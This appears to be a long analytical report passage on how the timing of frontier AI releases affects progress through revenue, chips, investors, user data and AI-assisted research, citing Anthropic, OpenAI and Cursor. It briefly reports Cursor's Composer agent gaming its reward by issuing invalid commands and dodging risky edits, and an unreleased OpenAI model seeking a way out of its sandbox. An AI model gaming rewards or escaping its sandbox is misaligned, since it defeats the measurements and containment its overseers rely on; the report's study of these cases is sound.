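Some sales may take little or no computing away from research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer the models through their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control the computing capacity involved and so may be unable to reassign it to research. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through these three companies. The developer keeps less of each dollar from these sales because the partner takes a cut.

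### Turning money into chips

Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity long before it needs it. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company linked this rise to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand surged while the stock of chips stayed as planned. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs were only four times as high.

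With the same lead time, chips bought with income from the filtered product would arrive too late for the example company's next model. The company releases the product on 1 April and starts training the next model on 1 September. Chips ordered with April's income would arrive between the following April and October, in time for the model after next at best.

A company can get chips faster if it pays more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments. This cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It made up about half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending that quarter, which rose to $9.9 billion from around $5.5 billion the quarter before. So supply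 limits did not stop a rich developer from expanding within months. It is unclear how many more chips Anthropic got, because part of the extra spending covered the higher price. Customers will also have used some of the added capacity.

Some of the new computing capacity comes from other developers. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX, the owner of xAI, about $3.1 billion a month to use Nvidia chips. Such a payment doesn't create new chips, but it can still advance the frontier if the buyer has better models than the seller. Developers can also outbid users who aren't building frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock of AI chips tripled, so OpenAI's share was rising. The top developers still used a minority of the total, so there is much more for them to bid for.

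A few months of extra sales can't much change how fast the supply of chips grows for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year as of November 2026. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled in a single quarter. Each chip also needs memory, a place in a data center and electricity, and a shortage of any of these can leave money unspent. Higher income can lead suppliers to build more factories and power stations, but those take years.

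Anthropic was short of chips but had plenty of money. As thezvi pointed out, it had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Three months later it held almost the same amount. Another $1 billion from an earlier release would have increased its holdings by less than 1 percent, and it is hard to think of a purchase in the following months that would have depended on that money.

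The same money looks smaller next to Anthropic's spending commitments. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its cash is almost twice the first year's payments. But about $447.5 billion falls due before December 2030, and Anthropic can't leave most of the large contracts just because demand is lower than expected. Tom's Hardware put the average cost of the five biggest at $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, well above even October's run rate. Paying for that will take much larger sales or more investors. Extra income in 2026 therefore probably does little for the models of early 2027. It probably does more for those of 2029 and 2030, when it may affect how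 much computing capacity the company can afford to keep or add.

Anthropic is also starting to buy its own chips and install them in rented data centers, a program it calls Anthropic Direct. It expects these chips to be cheaper than the short-term capacity they replace. But the program requires cash up front, so for a time it will use income that Anthropic could otherwise have spent on renting chips immediately.

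### How progress responds to more computing power

Suppose the chips do arrive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how the growth of computing power affects a model's time horizon, METR's measure of the longest task, timed by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a given reliability. In their model the horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. In a simplified form, with *g* for a growth rate and *k* and *s* for constants:

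*g*(horizon) = *k* × [*g*(compute) + *g*(algorithms)]

*g*(algorithms) = *s* × *g*(compute)

so *g*(horizon) = *k* × (1 + *s*) × *g*(compute).

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. The historical evidence for this is that both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues also ran experiments, but they describe that evidence as limited. OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly than in the past. Based on that projection, the model predicts that AI systems would manage month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than if the time horizon kept growing at its past rate.

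METR's researchers expected a weaker response. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they thought that limits on computing power would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. The disagreement is over whether algorithms can keep improving at the old rate when computing power grows more slowly. If each improvement takes larger experiments to find than the last, developers can't compensate for long.

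The seven years come from a slowdown that lasts for many years, so they don't measure the value of a release. A few months of extra sales give one developer a one-time increase of a few percent in its chips. Still, in the model, that increase contributes to progress in two ways, through a larger training run and through more experiments on algorithms.

Most of the extra chips would go to experiments. Final training runs are a small share of spending on research computing, as Epoch AI found for OpenAI and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A frontier company has many plausible ideas and has to test them to find out which work. Extra computing power helps a company most when it has a long queue of promising experiments, and less when its researchers are already struggling to keep up with the results.

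Commercial success can also draw computing power away from the largest training runs. OpenAI used less computing power for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, even though its spending on research computing was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI could have scaled up further, but this would have taken longer, and strong market pressure probably led the company not to wait. If this inference from outside the company is right, the need for a product to sell limited the computing power used to train GPT-5, even as sales helped pay for the next model.

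More recently, developers have begun using chips to run AI systems that do part of the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks this through coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Its August 2026 post *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees put the factor at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The gain over normal working pace therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. The group thinks employees probably overestimate the factor. Its lead forecaster on this point assumed a doubling every five months, slower than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to colleagues. The group expected an uplift of about 20 by the time AI can take over all of a developer's coding. In November it published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

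If uplift keeps growing like this, the same number of chips, and the income that pays for them, will yield more progress. But better software will also raise the output of the chips that developers already have, without extra sales. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that software alone cannot cause runaway progress. Someone who thinks it might will expect extra revenue to matter less in the end than their formula implies, because a company short of money could still improve quickly.

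### What investors pay for

Investors provide money based on the sales they expect, so a company can receive it long before customers pay. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure but took in less than $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and investors covered the gap. In November 2026 its share offering raised $81.3 billion, and a separate sale to six companies raised another $26 billion. Together, the two sales raised more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. If a release blocker changes what investors expect, the effect on funding could be larger than the lost sales.

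A developer can impress investors without releasing a model. It can publish test results, let a few customers try the model, or explain that the model is too capable to sell without further safeguards. Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June 2026, around the end of the Mythos hold, and InterCapital put the company's value at $965 billion. The hold had evidently not frightened investors away. But sales of Anthropic's other models were growing rapidly at the time, so this is weak evidence that investors would fund a developer on the strength of an unreleased model alone.

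Anthropic's November share offering gives some indication of how much a visible block might deter investors. By then the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and disclosed that it was putting off training its next model. It still sold the shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier, and increased their number from 825 million to 980 million. According to reports cited by NDTV Profit, investors wanted nearly seven times as many. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, less than the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. The pause might explain some of the difference, but Hindustan Times had given other reasons before the offering to expect a lower price: slowing growth, expensive computing power and the cost of buying chips.

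If investors look many years ahead, a single model that arrives six weeks late hardly changes the income they can expect by 2035. They would worry more if every stronger model were likely to be too dangerous for general sale. Safety research that removes this doubt, for instance by showing that safeguards against cyberattacks keep working as models improve, could raise investment by much more than its effect on any one release would suggest. It could do so even if it came too early or too late to change a particular release date.

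The chip shortage limits what Anthropic can buy with investors' money just as it does with customers' money, and most of what Anthropic had raised by June was still in the bank. Investment may help mainly by giving suppliers the confidence to sign long contracts. A chip maker or data center operator that has to build capacity for 2028 will want to know that the customer can pay. The six buyers in the $26 billion sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which design, make or rent out AI chips. As shareholders, they have some reason to want Anthropic well supplied, but it is not yet clear whether Anthropic will get chips any sooner as a result.

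### How rivals respond

A successful product can also lead competitors to spend more, as many people believe ChatGPT did. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout. If Anthropic's sales persuaded Google to raise even a tenth of that, that share would be $8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in all of 2025. Nobody outside Google knows the actual fraction, and Google had strong reasons to expand anyway, since it sells cloud computing to AI developers and builds its own frontier models.

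A rival may also start spending as soon as it learns of a strong model, even before that model's release. In that case, clearing the release blocker adds only the pressure of losing customers.

Anthropic's customers also finance its rivals more directly. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone has risen to about $121.3 billion, and its payments to SpaceX go to the owner of xAI. Anthropic's spending on computing power may therefore help pay for competing models as well as its own. Google can use its share to order more chips, but in the short run it would be bidding against Anthropic for much the same supply of memory, data centers and electricity.

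## What data from users adds

Data about how people use a model starts arriving on the day it is released, while income from the release can take more than a year to turn into chips. The data could therefore improve the next model, even if the income comes too late to do so. How much the data helps depends on what developers learn from it that they could not have learned before the release.

Data from users shows what people ask for. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, built its own test set, CursorBench, because public tests were so unlike real programming work. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench request is 390 characters long and requires changes to 181 lines of code. The public tests Cursor examined describe each task in 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and two of them typically require changes to only 7 to 10 lines.

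Customers also react to the answers they get by keeping, correcting or discarding them. When a model works as an agent, reading files and running commands to carry out a task in many steps, the developer can collect the whole record, including the point where the user stepped in. Customers run into faults that testers missed, and some try to misuse the model in ways nobody expected. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic told users that their data would help its systems detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. Data from one model's users can therefore help clear a release blocker for the next model.

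Not every release gives the developer all of this data. Cursor records users' reactions inside its own editor, but a developer that only supplies the model for another company's product may never learn whether the user kept the code.

### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor has described two systems that learn from customers. The older one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

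Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, so it has to choose a reward for each action. Suppose it wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance *p* that the user accepts it is at least 25 percent. It can assign 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent. Cursor's real formula also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

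The training method, called policy gradient, adjusts the model in the direction

∇*J* = average of [∇log π(*a*|*s*) × *R*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *J* is the average reward, π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward for doing so. Training makes an action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. The average has to be taken over the current model's actions. After Cursor updates the model, the old data no longer quite match its behavior, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data. In September 2025 each round took one and a half to two hours.

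The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers therefore got about as many useful suggestions as before and many fewer useless ones. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one made 79 and users accepted 32 percent of those, which is again about 25.

Composer, the second system, is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop that takes about five hours:

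1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these sessions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's internal numbers accordingly.
4. It runs the new version through CursorBench and other tests, in case something has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

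Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor made these measurements itself and published them without margins of error.

The loop also rewarded some bad behavior. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model could avoid a bad score on a hard task by issuing an invalid command. Later, Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with with real users than in a simulation, where cheating produces a higher score.

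### A better product or a stronger model?

Tab learned when not to make a suggestion, and Composer 1.5 became faster and somewhat less annoying. None of these results shows that a model gained a new ability. Customers will pay for such improvements, but frontier capability may not have advanced.

Cursor's largest published gain came from a different kind of training. Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, while Kimi K2.5, the openly available model on which Cursor built it, scored 36.0 percent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* credits the gain to further pretraining, mostly on code, and to reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. This gain can't be compared directly with the live results, because the benchmark measures something different. Composer 2 nearly caught up with the frontier in one field but did not advance it, since GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 percent on the same test.

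In the report, Cursor checked whether training made the model more able or only more consistent. It let the model attempt each problem several times and counted a success if any attempt worked. This score rose with training, and so did the average score. If training had only made the model pick its best existing answer more often, only the average would have risen. Jackson and colleagues published no such comparison for training on live users.

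Customers may have contributed to Composer 2 indirectly. Cursor chose its simulated tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product, which it could hardly have known without users. Published scores can't separate this contribution from that of the training methods or computing power. The same problem arises with the next version, Composer 2.5, whose improvement Cursor attributed to larger-scale training, more advanced simulated environments and new learning methods (Chowdhry 2026, in *Cursor*).

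Evidence from other industries is also inconclusive. ICLE, a law and economics research center that argues against treating data as a barrier to competition, found few empirical studies of whether customer data helps companies attract more customers, and little evidence that it does. Usage data could plausibly raise frontier capability, since agents need practice on long and vaguely described tasks, but Cursor's direct measurements support only the more modest claim that it improves products.

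### What companies have done

Anthropic's conduct suggests it expects more from user data. In August 2025 it began asking users of its free and paid consumer plans to let it train on their new chats and coding sessions. It said this would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, all frontier skills. The setting allows training unless the user opts out, according to Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days, so it presumably expects some of the data to stay useful for several generations of models.

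Anthropic's willingness to annoy some customers for this data is some evidence that the data is valuable, though a company may also collect data because it is cheap and might prove useful. Anthropic published no estimate of the benefit. The change also excluded business contracts and all use through the API (which lets other companies' software call the model), including through Amazon's and Google's clouds. If those exclusions still held in 2026, a large part of Anthropic's revenue came from use that did not add to its training data.

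OpenAI's decision to stop supplying models to Cursor is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI did not mention usage data when it explained the decision. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said its reason was that Elon Musk's companies had broken its contracts and terms of service before. It added that it had only a limited time to cancel after the change of ownership, and that it felt a new level of responsibility for how customers would use Astra.

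SpaceX made the purchase to get a strong coding agent, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies had already been training a model together for months, and SpaceX said it wanted to advance its "frontier AI capabilities". The price covered a popular product, its staff and its revenue, so it isn't a measure of what SpaceX would have paid for the data alone.

### When a lead in data lasts

The economists Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out when data from customers protects a company against a rival. In their model an incumbent, *I*, and an entrant, *E*, compete for the same customers in every period. A firm's product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to a customer, where *s* is its value without any customer data, *N* is the number of periods in which the firm has already served customers, and *f* is what it has learned from them.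 The entrant wins if *s*ᴱ − *s*ᴵ is at least Δ. In a shortened form,

Δ = (1 − δ) × the sum over *j* = 0, 1, 2, … of δʲ × [*f*ᴵ(*N*ᴵ + *j*) − *f*ᴱ(*N*ᴱ + *j*)],

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next period relative to the present one. Δ is therefore an average of the incumbent's advantage in learning, now and later, if each firm were to serve all the customers from now on. An entrant with less data can still win if it learns faster or can go on learning for longer. It then has more to gain from each customer and can afford to charge less at the start.

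If both firms learn in the same way and the incumbent is one period ahead, each bracket in the formula equals what one more period of use would add, which is close to zero once both have learned nearly all they can. In the invented example of the cyber filter, the company starts training its next model on 1 September. By then it has 153 days of data if it released on 1 April, and 62 if it released on 1 July. The earlier release adds almost nothing if nearly everything useful turns up in the first two months, but it gives the company about two and a half times as much to learn from if later days are as informative as the first.

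Which of these is closer to the truth depends on the task. Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that a smart thermostat soon learns when its owner likes the house warm, so rivals catch up easily. Driver assistance is at the other extreme. A moderate amount of driving may bring it to 90 percent accuracy, but the remaining rare cases matter most, and finding them takes far more driving. AI agents that work without supervision are probably more like driver assistance, because a single rare mistake can ruin hours of work.

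A lead also depends on data that rivals can't get elsewhere and improvements they can't copy. Cursor's accept-or-reject loop is easy to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version, but anyone who uses it still has to find users.

Some learning also stays with one customer. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot customized for a company, which improves as staff use it without improving the general model. This makes the customer less likely to switch but doesn't advance frontier capability.

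### Substitutes for customers

Developers can pay people for much of what customers provide free. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labelers, and released a new model only every few months. If so, live training on users contributed little to most of the strongest models of that time. *Rethinking Competition Regulation in Generative AI* (2025), a working paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that developers can buy training data or get it openly, so access to data does not currently keep new firms out. *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) argues instead that market power increasingly comes from controlling the flow of future data rather than from owning a large stock. Both may be right about different kinds of data, since a developer can buy solved programming problems but can't buy people's reactions to a model before they have used it.

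The startup x.ai (unrelated to Musk's xAI) is an older example of this. It made a software assistant that arranged meetings by email. Hagiu and Wright quote its founder, who was asked whether Google's huge store of emails and calendars was a threat. He said Google had no relevant data, because no human in those emails had ever been negotiating with a software agent.

Simulated tasks have a similar gap. They worked well for Composer 2 because a computer can reproduce a programming environment quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Jackson and colleagues give this difficulty as their main reason for training on real users.

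A developer's own staff can fill part of the gap. CursorBench came from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. At OpenAI, use by a few employees was enough to reveal that the unreleased long-running model would look for a way out of its sandbox. Staff are a poor substitute for doctors, lawyers or determined criminals, but they know programming and AI research very well, and these are the skills with which a model can most directly speed up development of the next one. Internal use may therefore replace customer use better for frontier progress than for the product as a whole.

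A developer can also collect data from users of its previous model while the new one waits for release. Anthropic, for example, kept selling other models during the hold on Mythos. The developer can have the new model attempt those users' tasks in a simulation and score the results. Users' reactions to the old model are less useful, because they are responses to a different model's work, and training on them makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. People also don't bring an old model the tasks they know it can't do. Cursor found that programmers handed over more long-running work, such as monitoring experiments, as agents improved.

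A few months' delay therefore probably matters little for short programming tasks, where simulations and staff serve nearly as well as customers. It may matter more for tasks that take an agent many hours. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on such work only every few hours or less often, so they will make fewer judgments, though each will cover a complete result. A developer that releases its model three months late can't quickly make up the missing judgments by running the loop faster.

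## How capabilities research raises the frontier

In the invented example, a better training method brought the next model forward by 20 days, but the example started with a method that already worked. Getting to that point takes time, and most of the work also requires chips. The capabilities team has to think of the method, try it on small models, check that it still helps on larger ones and persuade the company to risk an expensive training run on it.

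### From an idea to a training run

Researchers often test an idea by training two small models that differ only in the proposed change and comparing how much computation each needs to reach the same performance. If the old method needs *C* and the new one needs *C*/*f*, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is *f*. The method in the example cut a 100-day run to 80 days, so its gain is 100/80, or 1.25.

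Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran many comparisons of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out where past gains came from. Most single changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured gain was 7.9. A company therefore has to test a new method alongside everything it already uses, because a method that saves a fifth on its own may save only a few percent in combination.

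The team then repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and extends the trend to the size of the planned run. Small tests can mislead because a method may stop helping as models grow, or may look unremarkable on a small model and prove very valuable on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues think some methods may even make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers with few chips would have no reason to pursue those.

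If the method passes testing, the company uses it in a full training run. Changing methods during a 100-day run is risky, so a result that arrives a week after the start may have to wait for the next model. But a developer can repeat reinforcement learning on the same base model, as OpenAI hopes to do with later versions of GPT-6, so a better method for that stage can reach the frontier sooner.

Most research computing goes into experiments that test new methods rather than the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that such experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Capabilities research therefore also needs money. A company with brilliant researchers but no budget for experiments would find few methods it could trust.

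### Better algorithms and more chips

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from most of the changes they tested stayed the same as models grew. The main exception was replacing LSTMs with transformers, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computation that an LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that an early transformer would have a 352-fold gain at the computing budgets of 2023. The other exception was a correction to how developers divide computation between making a model larger and training it on more data, which added another factor of 3.7.

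Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Because gains multiply, they are easier to count as doublings, about 11.7 in all. These two changes produced about 10.4 of those, or 88 percent. If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of clever ideas came from growth in computing power, which made two existing ideas more and more valuable.

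By contrast, an earlier analysis by Anson Ho and others, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that methods that help more at larger scale made a negligible contribution. It fitted statistical models to data on hundreds of language models and estimated a larger total gain, about 22,000-fold. But newer models have also tended to be bigger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the methods directly, though their largest models had only 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and they had to extrapolate the trend by several orders of magnitude. Their experiments are more convincing about LSTMs and transformers, but they cover innovations only up to 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence about whether the methods of 2026 depend on scale to the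 same degree.

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several, including a tenfold gain that Ho estimated in a 2026 essay. The last column below shows how long it would take at each rate to improve efficiency by a factor of 1.25, the same gain as the method in the example.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Time needed for a gain of 1.25 |
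|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5 times | 201 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | 110 days |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | About 3 times | 74 days |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All stages of training | 3.5 times | 65 days |
| Ho, 2026 | All stages of training | 10 times | 35 days |

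(Cunningham and colleagues quote Gundlach's frontier estimate as 2.5 rather than 2.1.) The higher figures cover more stages of training, so they don't simply contradict the lower ones. Data are also poor for recent years, because developers have published little about the computing power behind models since 2024. Even with perfect data, the estimate would depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models whose efficiency grows by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't grow compared with ordinary transformers.

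This matters for the comparison with deployment unblocking because it affects how far a developer can get on better methods alone. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*,

where *A* stands for the quality of the algorithms and *T* for the computing power used in training. If *T* stays fixed, better algorithms stop helping once *A* exceeds it. Nobody thinks real models follow this formula exactly. But to the extent that they resemble it, capabilities research gets some of its effect from chips that somebody has to pay for, and income from an earlier release may be what pays for them.

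### What one more researcher adds

Suppose a developer hires another good researcher. She will probably contribute less than the average colleague, because the others have already picked the most promising problems and her improvements may overlap with theirs. Somebody else might also have found the same method a few months later, which further reduces her effect. She also needs chips for her experiments. If every chip is in use, her experiments delay someone else's, and the company gains only to the extent that hers are better.

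In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, guessed that 10 percent more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3 percent, given crowding and the importance of computing power. A year's progress would then take about 11 fewer days. He called the argument rough and gave no calculation. He seems to have assumed that the newcomers would be about as good as existing researchers and would not add computing power.

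It is possible to arrive at a similar number from spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company divides its research budget sensibly, the effect of a small increase in one input depends on that input's share of the budget. In a simple version,

research effort = researchers^*s* × computing^(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the share spent on researchers. They cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With *s* at one third, 10 percent more researchers increase research effort by about 3.2 percent. The agreement with Christiano may be a coincidence. The formula leaves out crowding, and some progress comes from larger training runs rather than from research, so the effect on overall progress should be smaller than the effect on research effort.

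Staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. After two years of that growth, 10 percent of the staff is as many people as 40 to 90 percent was in 2023, so each person's effect has shrunk even if Christiano's ratio still holds.

AI agents are a bigger complication. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A new researcher may now get much more done by directing many agents, but the agents also do work that once required more people, and they use chips that could have run experiments. But The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so people who do it well may be worth more than their share of the budget suggests.

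It isn't clear which of these effects is stronger. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Until developers publish answers to such questions, 3 percent remains a reasonable guess for newcomers without extra chips, but it could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

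### How methods reach rivals

A developer rarely keeps a good method to itself for long. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, study and build on. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI based its GPT models on it. Cursor built Composer 2 on an open-weight model from another company.

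Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into a single score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that open models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The general lag may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

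These figures measure how soon others reach the same level by any means, including their own research, so they don't measure the spread of ideas separately. They do suggest that someone else usually has a leading developer's methods, or equally effective ones, within a year.

The field's time gain can differ from the developer's because methods spread. Suppose the leading company would finish its next model on 1 June and a rival would reach the same level on 1 August. The rival finds a method that saves it 20 days, so it now finishes on 12 July. The frontier does not advance, because the leader still reaches that level first, on 1 June. If an engineer then leaves the rival and takes the method to the leader in time, the leader finishes on 12 May. The frontier has now advanced by 20 days, and the rival is two months behind again, as it was before it found the method.

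Developers therefore have good reason to keep their methods secret. Secrecy slows the field because competitors have to spend staff time and chips rediscovering what another developer already knows. A method that works best at large scale is also less valuable to a smaller company that adopts it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the largest budgets have gained far more from algorithmic progress than small ones have.

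### Models that help to build their successors

A new model can start helping with AI research as soon as its developer lets employees use it, even if it has no customers. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published ratings of AI's role in its own research and development, which Raj reported in detail in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

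Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and outsiders cannot check them.

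The measure shows who does the work but not how much faster the research goes. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because parts of the work that AI has not sped up come to dominate the schedule. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

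1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If AI did the work that takes up three quarters of research time eight times faster, research as a whole would go only 2.9 times faster. However fast that work became, the overall speedup could never exceed four times, because the rest would take as long as before. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research progress, since the extra code can go into experiments that fail.

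Research could speed up substantially without being fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing this possibility. METR also warned that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of surveys Anthropic relied on.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

When a better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one, progress feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if the developer never added another researcher or chip. Their condition is

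*r* × *e* × *k* > 1.

Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort when the model gains one ECI point, and *k* is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

They put *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate *k* at about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if *e* is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

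The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which comes to 9 percent per point over those 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it applies only to human work. If people account for a third of research effort, as in the spending formula above, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by only 1.6, an average of about 3 percent for each of the 16 points. But most of the reported gain came within seven months, so the latest points have probably added much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out the loop sustaining itself in the near future. With inputs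 this uncertain, relying on the margin that their estimate leaves would be rash.

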